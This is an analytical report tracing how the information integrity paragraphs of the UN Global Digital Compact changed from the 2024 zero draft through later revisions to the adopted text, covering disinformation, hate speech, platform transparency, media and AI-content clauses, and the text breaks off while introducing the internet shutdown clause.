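# How the information integrity section of the UN Global Digital Compact was negotiated

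## Where the Compact and its information integrity wording came from, 2021 to early 2024

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on how to govern digital technology. It covers internet access, data, human rights online and artificial intelligence (AI). Member states adopted it at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. Its "Information integrity" section deals with false information, hate speech, the transparency of online platforms and AI-generated content.

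The Compact is not a treaty. States do not ratify it, and disregarding it does not break international law. Global Partners Digital, in *The UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024), counted it among a growing number of non-binding frameworks. Its practical effect comes through later texts that reuse its wording. Diplomats call wording that states have already accepted in a UN document "agreed language", and it meets much less resistance than a new phrase would. This is one reason delegations will spend weeks negotiating a single verb.

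Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, ran the process and wrote every draft. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the talks, the first pair came from Rwanda and Sweden and took office in October 2022. Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's a year later. The co-facilitators spent most of 2023 gathering views, including through eight themed discussions, or "deep dives". In September they issued a paper summarizing what they had heard, which listed disinformation and hate speech among the issues a compact could address. Governments began negotiating the wording only in April 2024.

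Such negotiations proceed in readings, in which delegations go through a draft and say what they want added or deleted. The co-facilitators then write a revision that they think more states can accept. The zero draft of the Compact, dated 1 April 2024, was followed by four revisions, Rev. 1 to Rev. 4. Anyone can compare two drafts to see what changed, but because the co-facilitators write the revisions, there is often no public record of the request behind a change.

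Once a draft looks close to acceptable, the co-facilitators place it under a silence procedure, which means it counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Objecting is called "breaking silence", and states did this over the Compact in the summer of 2024. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, can then adopt the resulting text without a vote, even if some governments dislike parts of it. A state may deliver an explanation of position, which records how it reads the text or what it does not accept in it. It may also dissociate itself from a paragraph or the whole text, which means declaring that it is not part of the consensus on it.

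### How "information integrity" entered UN usage

The Compact and its information integrity wording both go back to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He proposed that governments agree a digital compact at a future summit, and his list of possible subjects included accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content. He separately called for a "global code of conduct that promotes integrity in public information". Governments were to negotiate the compact, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, while the UN's Department of Global Communications worked on the code.

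By 2023 "integrity in public information" had become "information integrity". Guterres used the new phrase in the title of a policy brief for the summit, the United Nations' *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), and defined it as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". Disinformation, misinformation and hate speech threaten it. In the brief, disinformation is falsehood spread with intent to deceive and do harm, while misinformation is falsehood spread in good faith. Guterres admitted that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because people who believe a deliberate lie soon help spread it. He took his working definition of hate speech from an earlier UN strategy. It covers communication that attacks or demeans people for who they are, for example because of their religion, ethnicity or gender.

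None of these definitions was universally accepted, and UN bodies disagreed among themselves. The brief quotes a UN expert on free expression who says disinformation requires intent to cause serious social harm. It also cites UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which says false or misleading content can count as disinformation whatever the motive of the person sharing it. That definition leaves little for the term "misinformation" to cover. Guterres argued that the lack of definitions agreed by governments was no reason for inaction. However, a government that commits to fighting something undefined can then define it domestically.

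The brief also sketched the code of conduct, in nine principles with recommendations under each. Under it, everyone, including states, should refrain from using or amplifying disinformation. States should not use measures against disinformation to block legitimate opinion, whether by shutting down the internet or by banning media outlets. The heaviest demands were on platforms, which should disclose how their algorithms, content moderation and advertising work, give researchers access to data, and move away from business models that put engagement above rights and safety. An independent observatory might check on those who signed up.

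The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under Guterres, wrote the code. Officials had briefed governments and taken comments, but governments had not negotiated any of the text. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, objected to this in September 2023. Speaking for the bloc, Cuba's ambassador thanked the Secretariat for its briefing but said the briefing was insufficient (Group of 77, 2023). He said the code should stay outside the Summit of the Future unless it went through consultations driven by member states. The bloc did not reject a code, but it wanted governments to write it.

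On 24 June 2024, the United Nations (2024) published the Global Principles for Information Integrity, which were no longer called a code. They have five headings, with recommendations for technology companies, advertisers, news media, states and others. The bloc's objection may have caused the change of form, but this is a guess that the timing allows. The Principles came out two days before Rev. 2 of the Compact, and the Secretariat offered them to governments as "a resource" for that negotiation. Like the brief, they were not a negotiated text.

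The idea had also widened. The brief defined integrity as a property of information, which can be tested claim by claim. In the Principles, it "entails a pluralistic information space" where people can seek and share ideas freely and safely. The change makes it natural to think first of press freedom and a choice of sources instead of correcting or removing falsehoods. Global Partners Digital welcomed the reference to pluralism but regretted that human rights, a stand-alone principle in the brief, had become a general theme. It also doubted that a voluntary text with no follow-up mechanism would achieve much.

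### Wording that governments had already accepted

General Assembly resolution 76/227 was the obvious source of language that governments had already backed. Pakistan tabled the draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2021. The official text, the UN General Assembly's *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (2022), contains provisions to suit nearly every side. States affirmed their responsibility to counter disinformation that undermines peace and cooperation, but only in accordance with human rights law. Responses must respect legality, necessity and proportionality, which in practice means that a restriction on speech must be based on a precise law and be the least burdensome one that achieves its purpose.

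The Assembly encouraged social media companies to review their business models, stressed that they should examine how ranking systems amplify disinformation, and called on them to publish clear and narrowly defined content policies. It also recalled that freedom of expression carries "special duties and responsibilities", a phrase from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across frontiers and also sets the conditions for limiting it, so defenders of free speech and governments that want to restrict it can each quote a different part.

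The resolution also has gaps. It does not define disinformation or use the word "misinformation". The Assembly only "takes note" of Guterres's call for a code of conduct, a formula that signals neither approval nor disapproval, and it keeps his words about integrity in quotation marks. It acknowledges that both states and private actors spread falsehoods but does not ask states to stop. The Human Rights Council, a smaller UN body of 47 elected members, went further in 2022. It wanted states to refrain from conducting or sponsoring disinformation campaigns at home or abroad, according to Power Law Africa's *UN Human Rights Council passes resolution on disinformation* (2022).

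Canada and the Netherlands developed the term further outside the UN, leading a group of governments that issued the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online in 2023. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) reproduces the text in *Global declaration on information integrity online*. The signatories defined information integrity as "an information ecosystem that produces accurate, trustworthy, and reliable information", and added that people should encounter a variety of ideas. They promised not to restrict expression "under the guise of countering disinformation" and not to sponsor campaigns of deliberate falsehood against courts or democratic processes. They asked platforms for plain-language explanations of what their algorithms prioritise, safeguards against making money from falsehoods, and a way to appeal against moderation decisions.

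Diplomats could cite the Declaration as proof that some governments had accepted the term "information integrity". A government that had not joined was not bound by the Declaration, and could reasonably see the term as belonging to one group of countries.

### What governments asked for before the first draft

Governments preparing for the Compact often used the headings from *Our Common Agenda*. The European Union (EU) and China therefore both wrote a section on accountability for discrimination and misleading content, but the two sections have little in common.

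The European Union (2023) wrote about platforms and covert foreign campaigns, and wanted international principles on "information manipulation and interference". These would come with voluntary commitments to cut off advertising money for disinformation, disclose who pays for political advertising, make algorithms more transparent and give researchers data. The EU said platforms should reduce the risks their services create and be accountable for doing so. It also said public authorities should not take part in covert manipulation of elections, and any limit on speech had to meet the tests of human rights law. EU diplomats repeated most of this in an *EU Statement* (2023) on 25 May, at the Compact's deep dive on digital trust and security.

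In *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed under the same heading content that states should prevent people from publishing, including information that endangers national security or incites subversion and secession, rumours invented and knowingly spread to disturb the economic and social order, terrorist rhetoric, racial hatred and slander. The ministry accepted that citizens have rights online, but held that states are entitled to manage and regulate the flow of information on the internet.

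Critics of disinformation laws fear much of what is on the Chinese list. Two months earlier, an *EU Statement* (2023) on the planned code of conduct had warned that some governments were using the word "disinformation" as cover for cracking down on free expression, and that a code that failed to say exactly what it was aimed at would invite the same abuse. The United Nations brief gives some support for this worry, citing a count of at least 70 laws on digital platforms that states had adopted or considered within about four years. Guterres wrote that some of these laws were so broad that they silenced speech protected by international law, and that many governments had used worries about false information as a pretext for going after journalists and opponents.

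Others worried more about falsehoods spread by foreign states, but they disagreed about which states were responsible. The *Statement on behalf of the Baltic States* from Lithuania's Permanent Mission to the UN accused Russia of manipulating audiences in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East to justify its war on Ukraine, and criticized platforms for acting against this in too few regions and languages. Britain told the UN's Committee on Information in April 2023 that Moscow used Security Council meetings to spread conspiracy theories about bioweapons. At the same meeting, according to the UN press release, North Korea accused the United States and other Western countries of spreading disinformation to overthrow governments, and Belarus, which welcomed the idea of a code, complained that its official websites were blocked in the United States.

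States disagreed least about the power of platforms. Guterres's brief describes companies that profit from content that provokes strong emotion and badly underfund moderation in languages other than English. Developing countries had good reason to share the complaint about moderation. At a Compact consultation on 29 February 2024, Colombia asked for strong accountability for the private firms that shape what people see online, and Iran wanted technology companies to behave responsibly. (These accounts come from Digital Watch (2024), whose session summaries are machine-generated and unofficial.) States did disagree about who should supervise the companies. According to a United Nations press release from October 2023, Thailand said that regulating platforms must remain primarily the job of member states.

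States that invoke sovereignty start from that point and go much further. The Group of 77 quoted Guterres's own brief, which said that work on information integrity must rest on human rights law and on "the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention in domestic affairs". The group added that each country should manage access under its own laws and culture, and that any interpretation of free speech must keep the balance of Article 19. In February 2024, Bangladesh asked for digital sovereignty to be a principal concept of the Compact. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN has claimed that each state has a sovereign right to secure its "national information space", but it did so in the UN's cybersecurity talks and not, as far as the documents show, in the Compact consultations.

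There is a fair case for this view, since societies differ in what they tolerate and poorer countries have had little say in rules that foreign companies write and enforce. But governments disagree about what "interference" means. The EU uses the word for covert manipulation, often by a foreign state, and its remedy is exposure and transparency. A government that regards its information space as territory can apply the word to any unwelcome reporting from abroad and treat control as the remedy. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, rejected the idea that human rights and state sovereignty have to be traded against each other. That works as a principle, but it does not settle who decides when a report is false.

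These positions do not divide neatly by bloc. Colombia belongs to the Group of 77 but put human rights first. China opposed using AI to spread false information or meddle in other countries' affairs, which is close to what the EU wanted, though the two started from opposite positions. At the September meeting where the Group of 77 also spoke, the European Union (2023) praised the planned code as guardrails for governments and others, and did not share the Group's objection to the process.

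The co-facilitators' outline of February 2024 had a heading on an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space, but Digital Watch notes that it offered no specific language. Governments had until 8 March to send written comments. The zero draft followed on 1 April and included information integrity. Guterres's 2023 brief is the most likely source of the term, because he had described its principles as interlinked with his proposals for the Compact, but this is an inference from the sequence of texts.

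## Three public drafts, April to June 2024

The zero draft of 1 April had three paragraphs on information integrity, 30 to 32. They first described the problem and made a general promise, then set out what governments would do by 2030, and ended with requests to technology companies. The co-facilitators kept this order in both revisions but split the opening paragraph in two, so the section has four paragraphs, 32 to 35, in Rev. 1 and Rev. 2.

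The co-facilitators, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, presented the zero draft to governments on 5 April. The machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) suggests that few delegations focused on this section. The EU listed six priorities, none of them information integrity. The Group of 77 talked mostly about technology transfer, data and money. Canada briefly welcomed the commitments on information integrity, and the United States was pleased to see transparency for platforms. Guatemala wanted to fight misinformation and address hate speech while guaranteeing freedom of expression and of the press. Armenia asked for stronger language on online harms, including hate speech. Iran said platforms should obey the rules of the countries where they operate.

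These were opening remarks. Delegations sent detailed proposals in writing and explained them at a first reading on 2 and 3 May, three weeks later than planned because the Group of 77 had asked for more time. In their cover letter to Rev. 1, Eneström and Milambo (2024) wrote that they had drawn on these contributions, but they did not say which government had asked for what. Most explanations of why a phrase changed are therefore inferences from the wording and the timing. Eneström and Milambo set a second reading for 6 and 7 June and hoped to circulate Rev. 2 before a meeting of ambassadors on 20 June, but it came out on 26 June.

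| | Zero draft, 1 April | Rev. 1, 15 May | Rev. 2, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "counter disinformation" | strengthen cooperation to "address the challenge of mis- and disinformation online" | the same, with "hate speech" added |
| Safeguard | "human rights and freedom of expression" | "human rights" | "international law" |
| Effect of technology on peace and security | "create risks" | "create risks" | "amplify risks" |
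| Media to strengthen | "public service media" | "independent public interest media" | "independent and public interest media", with support for journalists |
| What platforms should be open about | terms of service, moderation policies | also their handling of personal data | also algorithms |
| AI problem to tackle | "AI-generated deception" | "AI-generated deceptive information and censorship" | "AI-enabled deceptive information and censorship" |

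### A softer promise about more kinds of speech

The zero draft would have committed states to "counter disinformation". That meant acting against content at home as well as abroad, and a government could have cited the commitment in support of a law against false news. Rev. 1 instead committed states to strengthen international cooperation on the problem, which a state can do by exchanging information with other states. The change was probably good for free expression, because the new wording requires less action from governments and gives them less support for such a law.

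The co-facilitators partly reversed this gain by adding misinformation to the promise. The zero draft used the word only in a request for research data, and its promise concerned disinformation. From Rev. 1 onwards, the promise also covered misinformation, which includes falsehoods that people pass on in good faith. None of the drafts defines either term, and some officials already interpreted them broadly. According to the April transcript, Interpol's representative mentioned misinformation as an example of cybercrime.

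Rev. 2 brought back the stronger verb, "counter", a few paragraphs earlier, in the section on digital trust and safety. The zero draft of that section had states "eliminate and prevent" a list of harms, including disinformation. This became "prevent and address" in the United Nations text of Rev. 1, and "counter and address" in Rev. 2. A government that wanted a UN commitment to counter false information could therefore still find one in Rev. 2, in paragraph 29 instead of paragraph 33.

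Hate speech had been on that same list since April. The United Nations text of Rev. 2 also added it to the information integrity section, in the main promise, the request for research data and the AI clause. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists this among the notable additions. Armenia and Guatemala had raised hate speech in April, but neither is on record as asking for it in this section. Guterres had grouped hate speech with false information in his 2023 brief, which any delegation could have cited as a precedent.

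Adding hate speech extended "information integrity" to some content that is harmful without being inaccurate. Misinformation and disinformation are false, at least in principle, and someone can check them. But a slur may contain no factual claim, and people can use a true statistic to demean a group, so deciding what counts as hateful calls for a different kind of judgement. States that want to protect minorities have good reasons to include hate speech, though governments have used laws against it to target critics as well as bigots.

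The co-facilitators broadened the description of the danger before softening it. In the zero draft, states recognized that technology can make it easier to manipulate information in ways that harm people and create risks for peace and security. In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators added damage to human rights and to the UN's development goals to the list of dangers. The mention of human rights matters because governments can violate them by manipulating information themselves, so the text no longer presents governments only as protectors against false information.

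Rev. 2 said that technology could "amplify" risks for peace and security, where the previous text had said "create". The new verb implies that manipulated information worsens existing conflicts rather than causing them. This makes it slightly harder to argue that speech alone is a threat to international peace, and such a threat allows the Security Council to impose binding measures on a state. The change also fits the rest of Rev. 2, where Digital Watch noticed new references to the "non-military domain". These suggest that some delegations wanted to keep the Compact away from security questions, though the Holy See had said in April that it would support language on peace and security.

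### Requests to companies, and the AI clause

The compact was a non-binding agreement among states and could not oblige companies to act, so every line about platforms began with "call on". These requests were still more concrete than most of the governments' own commitments, and they became more demanding with each draft.

In the April draft, states asked platforms to be more transparent and accountable, including by explaining their terms of service and content moderation policies in local languages. The language request responded to a complaint from poorer countries, where users may be unable to read the rules under which a company removes their posts. In Rev. 1, the co-facilitators added the handling of personal data, so that users could give informed consent. The digital rights alliance AUDRi also noted this point. Rev. 2 also covered withdrawing consent, and extended the request from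 social media platforms to technology companies in general.

Two small edits in Rev. 2 may matter more. "Content moderation policies" became "content moderation", so companies can be asked what they remove as well as what their rules are. Rev. 2 also added "algorithms" to the list. A platform can publish all its rules while its ranking system still pushes a false story to millions of people. The EU and Guterres had both asked for algorithmic transparency in 2023, so the addition cannot be credited to either with any confidence.

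The request for research data would help outsiders test platforms' claims about themselves. Without it, researchers have to rely on what companies choose to release or what they can collect from public pages. States wanted the data to build "an evidence base" for government and industry policy. Rev. 1 added safeguards for users' privacy and made transparency and accountability a purpose of access, and Rev. 2 extended the research to hate speech. All three drafts left open who counts as a researcher, which data a platform must hand over, and what happens if it refuses.

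The AI clause was in the section from the start. Its most likely source is the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted on 21 March 2024, eleven days before the zero draft. The clause closely resembles the resolution's text encouraging tools, such as watermarking and labelling, that help people recognize AI-generated content. Milambo told delegates in April that the priorities in the Compact's AI chapter came partly from the resolution, but he did not say this about the information integrity section.

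In the zero draft, states asked companies to reduce the risks of "AI-generated deception" by identifying material as AI-generated, certifying where a file came from, or adding a watermark, which is a signal in an image, sound or text that software can detect. These methods leave the content in place and tell people about its origin. They work best when everyone cooperates, because someone who wants to deceive can use a tool that adds no watermark. Labelling a picture as machine-made also doesn't tell people whether it is misleading.

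Rev. 2 added that companies should build "safeguards into AI model training processes", so that a model is less likely to produce harmful material. It also added hate speech and discrimination to the harms and changed "AI-generated" to "AI-enabled", which can cover a lie that a person wrote and an AI system targeted or spread. Training safeguards could do more than labels to reduce abuse, but they raise a harder question about free expression because they determine in advance what a model will help people say, while labels let readers judge for themselves. The co-facilitators did not attach a human rights condition to the clause.

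The word "censorship" may have been an attempt to deal with this. It first appeared in Rev. 1, where companies were to reduce the risks of AI-generated "deceptive information and censorship". The phrase is awkward, since AI does not generate censorship in the way it generates a fake photograph. It most naturally refers to automated systems suppressing lawful speech, either because a platform's filter is crude or because a government uses AI to find and remove criticism. On that reading, companies were to guard against both letting falsehoods through and blocking legitimate speech. But the clause applied only to companies, so it did not cover a state that ran its own AI filter. The word "censorship" stayed in Rev. 2 but was absent from the adopted text.

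### Media, journalists and fact-based information

The media clause originally referred to "public service media". In some countries this means a broadcaster with public funding and legal protection from ministers. In others the state broadcaster says what the government wants, and a promise to strengthen it could worsen the information available to the public. Rev. 1 dealt with this by changing the term to "independent public interest media", which meant an outlet had to be independent as well as serve the public.

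In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators changed "independent public interest media" to "independent and public interest media". The new phrase could still mean media that are both independent and in the public interest, or it could mean two separate groups. On the second reading, a government could strengthen a broadcaster it considers to be in the public interest without having to show that the broadcaster is independent. The co-facilitators also added support for journalists and media workers, which was a clearer improvement because it covers people as well as institutions.

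Press freedom groups had asked for much more. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) and ten other civil society organizations founded the Forum on Information and Democracy, which, as RSF (2024) explained, makes policy recommendations to a partnership of governments. According to the Forum's *Setting a democratic ambition for the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), RSF and the Forum joined Derechos Digitales and Research ICT Africa in April to ask for a Compact closer to the partnership's principles and to the UN's guidance on business and human rights. The four organizations sent comments on the zero draft to the partnership's 52 member states.

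The Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum & RSF encourage governments to strengthen their commitment* (2024) proposed exact wording for Rev. 1 on 11 June, four days after the scheduled end of the second reading. The Forum and RSF wanted states to strengthen outlets certified under schemes such as the Journalism Trust Initiative, a newsroom standard that RSF itself started. A new paragraph would have committed states to protect journalists from online harassment, help media earn a sustainable income from digital publishing, and ensure that platforms gave independent public interest media due prominence. Platforms would also have had to offer users alternative recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a feed, including some that do not optimize for engagement.

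Rev. 2 included none of these proposals as written. It contained support for journalists and media workers, but not the specific protections in the proposed paragraph. It also contained a request for openness about algorithms, which is weaker than a right to choose between them. The groups may have influenced both changes, but other participants could have asked for the same things. The certification scheme was always a difficult request because governments that distrust Western press freedom organizations were unlikely to let one of them help decide which media deserve support.

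The Forum and RSF welcomed a new commitment in Rev. 1, paragraph 34(c), under which states would provide and spread "independent, fact-based, timely, targeted, clear, accessible, multilingual and science-based information". The co-facilitators left it unchanged in Rev. 2. Governments would answer falsehoods with better information, without having to remove anything, which can save lives during an epidemic or a flood. However, information that a ministry publishes is not independent of the ministry. The commitment works better where states "facilitate access", for instance by opening official data or leaving foreign news sites unblocked.

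Two neighbouring commitments changed as well. Under the April draft, states would have designed "digital training curricula" so that people could deal with content safely and critically. By Rev. 2 these had become courses in media and information literacy, which is more about judging sources than using computers. The April draft also promoted access to information "in conflict and crisis situations". In Rev. 1 the co-facilitators removed "conflict" and limited the commitment to "reliable and accurate" information. Article 19, however, protects information of all kinds. In a crisis the authorities often decide what is reliable, and people caught in a war may need reports that their government would never describe that way.

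### Did "international law" weaken the safeguard?

All three drafts put a condition on the promise to deal with false information. In the April draft, states had to act consistently with "human rights and freedom of expression". Freedom of expression is already a human right, but naming it separately was a useful reminder of the right that a campaign against disinformation is most likely to damage. Rev. 1 dropped the reference to freedom of expression, and Rev. 2 replaced "human rights" with "international law".

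One can argue that nothing was lost, because human rights law is part of international law and the opening paragraphs of Rev. 2 name it as such. A state that has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and jails a reporter under a vague false-news law violates Article 19, so it is not acting consistently with international law. The new phrase could even be firmer, since international law consists of obligations, while politicians sometimes use "human rights" to mean a loose set of values.

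But international law also includes sovereignty and non-intervention, the principles that the Group of 77 had already invoked over the planned code of conduct. A government that blocks a foreign broadcaster can appeal to these principles, and paragraph 33 no longer calls on it to consider human rights first. Treaties bind only the states that join them, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so a reference to "international law" places fewer demands on China over free expression than one to "human rights" might. If the aim had been precision about legal obligations, the text could have used "international human rights law". Governments had already accepted a condition based on human rights law in resolution 76/227.

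The rest of Rev. 2 gives each side some support. In paragraph 23(a), on national legislation, the co-facilitators wrote "international law, including international human rights law", so a lawyer could argue that they deliberately left the reference to human rights law out of paragraph 33. However, the paragraph on internet shutdowns requires restrictions on freedom of expression to comply with international law, "including with the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". Those are human rights tests, so "international law" plainly includes human rights law there. The co-facilitators had added freedom of expression to that paragraph in the same revision.

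They also added a commitment in the human rights section, 23(d), that states would "refrain from imposing restrictions on the free flow of information and ideas" where these are inconsistent with their obligations under international law. It is broader than the safeguard in paragraph 33 because it applies whether or not a government justifies a restriction as a response to disinformation. It is also directed at governments, which often impose the restrictions. But states promise only to respect obligations they already have, so anyone who finds paragraph 33 too vague will have the same objection to 23(d).

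On balance the safeguard became weaker, although the legal obligations behind it stayed the same. Paragraph 33 of Rev. 2 does not mention human rights. Someone reading the whole draft can find the human rights content in paragraph 23(d), but once paragraph 33 is agreed language, diplomats can reuse it without 23(d).

Civil society groups had asked for changes in the opposite direction. In April, Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) called for responses to online harms to be based on international human rights law, including necessity and proportionality. Its *GPD responds to Revision 1 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024), published on 11 June, described an improvement but still asked for more references to that law. The Forum and RSF wanted to keep "human rights" in paragraph 33 and add the principles of their partnership, which most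 UN members had not joined. Their most useful proposal was to state in the new journalism paragraph that laws based on vague ideas such as "false news" are incompatible with international standards and that states should avoid them. This sentence, which is missing from Rev. 2, would have made clear to governments what the safeguard rules out.

The groups made their main argument about the wording in July, after a further revision. In the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and 35 other signatories asked states to name international human rights law throughout the text, while still treating it as part of international law. Their example was paragraph 30(d), on surveillance and encryption, rather than the text on information integrity. The zero draft had tied laws on surveillance and encryption to standards that included privacy, freedom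 of expression and due process. The co-facilitators had reduced these to "international law" in Rev. 1, so paragraph 33 was the second place where a general safeguard replaced a specific one.

The European Union noticed the trend too, and on 1 July, five days after Rev. 2 came out, it told the other delegations that it regretted "the weakening of the human rights references". Its example was a proposed UN service to advise governments and companies on human rights and technology. States had supported the service in Rev. 1 but only took note of it in Rev. 2, with no new money. The EU did not mention paragraph 33 either. It was still studying the draft, but it said the final text had to be rooted in the international human rights framework.

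## Closed negotiations and the final wording, July to September 2024

Governments had only a week to discuss Rev. 2. The last consultation was due on 3 July, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), a blog analysis published during the talks. The co-facilitators then issued Rev. 3, dated 11 July, and immediately placed it under silence procedure. The deadline was 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July, so governments had less than a week, including a weekend, to decide whether to accept a text of more than seventy paragraphs.

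Many delegations broke silence. Surasky names the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and indicates that there were others. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) puts the number at more than ten states. The two accounts are compatible, since a bloc can count as one objector or as dozens.

Neither account says which governments raised which objections. Surasky learned indirectly that the most serious ones concerned internet governance (paragraphs 26 to 28), AI governance (49 to 56) and the follow-up to the Compact (63 to 72). The DNS Research Federation's commentary *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) quotes a government official who wrote on a mailing list for internet governance specialists that one could assume objections on "most issues of importance to us".

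The information integrity section, paragraphs 32 to 35, falls outside all three ranges. DNSRF explains that under a silence procedure, only the passages that someone objects to are open for renegotiation. This is the most likely reason the section hardly changed after mid-July. Some governments may still have been unhappy with the wording on disinformation but let it pass because they were fighting over who runs the internet.

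The co-facilitators had published the first three drafts but did not publish Rev. 3, so outsiders had to work from a leaked copy. From this point there is even less evidence about who wanted which change.

### What Rev. 3 changed

The leaked draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), keeps the four paragraphs of Rev. 2. The wording of the main promise and its safeguard, "in a manner consistent with international law", did not change from Rev. 2 through to adoption. The co-facilitators made five substantive changes elsewhere in the section.

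| | Rev. 2, 26 June | Rev. 3, 11 July | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and security | technology can "amplify risks for international peace and security" | no mention | no mention |
| Media to strengthen | "independent and public interest media" | "independent and public media" | as in Rev. 3 |
| Algorithms that platforms should be open about | "algorithms" | "recommendation algorithms" | as in Rev. 3 |
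| AI problem to tackle | "AI-enabled deceptive information and censorship" | "AI-enabled content" | as in Rev. 3, with "AI" spelled out |
| Work by UN bodies | none | "promote evidence gathering" | encourage them to "assess the impact" |

The final media clause refers to "public media", which is close to the phrase it started with in April, "public service media". The wording keeps the ambiguity of Rev. 2 and makes it easier for a government to count money for the state broadcaster towards the commitment. Under "public interest media", a government would at least have had to make some argument about whom the broadcaster serves.

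The co-facilitators removed "censorship" from the AI clause. It was the only word in the section that described the suppression of speech as a problem. They may just have been tidying up an awkward phrase, or governments that filter the internet could have asked for the deletion. The clause also no longer mentioned deception, which is odd in a section on information integrity. Under the new wording, companies should counter "potential harms, including hate speech and discrimination", from any AI-enabled content. The remedies did not change, and most of them (labels, watermarks, certificates of origin) address deception and do little about hate speech.

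The narrower word "recommendation" also leaves out the algorithms platforms use to decide who sees which advertisement, although the EU had asked in 2023 for openness about political advertising. A company could now do what states asked by explaining how it ranks posts, without explaining how it targets adverts.

One change just outside the section, under digital trust and safety, was probably an improvement. Under Rev. 2, states would have developed common standards to address "unlawful and harmful content" on platforms. Rev. 3 changed this to content "that causes harm to individuals", and the phrase remained in the adopted text. Vague speech laws tend to protect the state or public order, so a government will find less support for them in a text about harm to individuals. The new phrase also doesn't depend on what a government has made unlawful.

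### Where the reference to peace and security went

In Rev. 2, the section's opening paragraph ended with the risks to international peace and security. The co-facilitators cut those words in Rev. 3, leaving harm to people, societies, human rights and the UN's development goals. They also added to paragraph 4 that states would pursue the whole Compact "in the non-military domain". The phrase had appeared four times in Rev. 2, about narrower matters. Kiki Fong Lim noticed this in a discussion that Alexander (2024), an internet governance specialist at American University, had started on the same mailing list.

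A link between the two edits is plausible but unproven. A government that wanted to keep security out of the Compact could have asked for both, and Surasky discusses them side by side. But the limit in paragraph 4 did not make the deletion necessary, because rumours can set communities against each other without any army taking part, and much of the UN's work on preventing conflict is civilian.

States kept the idea that disinformation endangers peace, but put it in the main declaration, the Pact, rather than the Compact. In paragraph 39(g) of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), they decide to address false information, hate speech and incitement as "risks to sustaining peace", whether or not the material spreads through digital platforms. The paragraph is part of Action 18, on building and sustaining peace, in the chapter on international peace and security of the official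 edition, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). Different ambassadors ran the talks on the Pact, so this may not have been a deliberate swap.

The Pact's wording is better for free expression than the Compact's in one respect. States must respect "the right to freedom of expression and to privacy" while they address these risks, and must ensure unhindered access to the internet. The Compact's information integrity section has named neither right since Rev. 1. However, the Pact's sentence ends with "in accordance with international law, domestic legislation and national policies", and a government with a strict false-news law could use the last two terms to defend it.

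The phrase that the co-facilitators deleted from the Compact was about peace between states, whereas the Pact treats disinformation first of all as a matter for national governments. Paragraph 39 of the Pact opens with each state's responsibility for preventing conflict in its own country. Action 27 does treat new technologies as a possible threat to peace between states, but it lists weapons in space, autonomous weapons and military AI, and does not mention manipulated information.

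The "non-military" limit may matter more than the deletion. Armed forces run influence campaigns, and a government could argue that these fall outside all its commitments in the Compact. Paragraph 4 contains no definition that would settle this. Fong Lim asked whether the military domain might include intelligence operations or the use of troops against civilians during unrest, and nobody in the discussion had an answer.

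### Rev. 4 and the text of 6 September

By 27 July the co-facilitators had called governments to informal talks on 19 August about the contested passages, according to a message that Rosas quoted in *GDC updates* (2024). Rev. 4 followed on 27 August, again under the silence procedure and without official publication. A copy was circulating among specialists the next morning. In the discussion that Alexander started that day, Wolfgang Kleinwächter gave the silence deadline as 3 p.m. on 29 August.

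It is unclear whether any government formally broke silence a second time. Someone probably objected, because the co-facilitators made further changes before they sent a final text, dated 6 September, to the President of the General Assembly. In a later discussion that began with *Latest on GDC* (Alexander, 2024), Jordan Carter reported that a comparison of the two versions showed differences only in paragraphs 29(d) and 31(f). Justin Fair, a US State Department official, confirmed that the co-facilitators had changed two paragraphs. Fair added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were busy with the Pact.

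Neither paragraph is in the information integrity section, which had only one substantive change after Rev. 3. In Rev. 3, states would "promote evidence gathering by UN entities" on how misinformation and disinformation affect the development goals. In the adopted text, they only "encourage" those entities "to assess the impact". If Carter and Fair were right, the new wording must therefore have come in with Rev. 4.

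The difference is modest. Evidence gathering suggests going into countries to collect data, while officials can assess an impact at their desks from existing studies. Promoting something can also involve money or access, while encouraging it requires neither. But an assessment requires a conclusion, which evidence gathering does not, so a UN agency that wanted to use the clause could still say something uncomfortable.

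Some governments evidently worried about giving UN staff new tasks, and that, rather than disinformation, is probably why the clause on evidence changed. In Rev. 3, states had "requested" several UN agencies to support the Compact. In the adopted text, they "invite" the agencies to do so, and only "within their existing mandates". The UN human rights office may advise on technology within its "existing mandate" and with voluntary funds.

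### The clause on internet shutdowns

Paragraph 29(d), on internet shutdowns, was much harder to negotiate. It was in the part on internet governance, one of the three subjects over which governments had broken silence. Governments sometimes justify cutting off the internet or blocking one service as a way to stop rumours, so the clause directly concerns what they may do in the name of information integrity.

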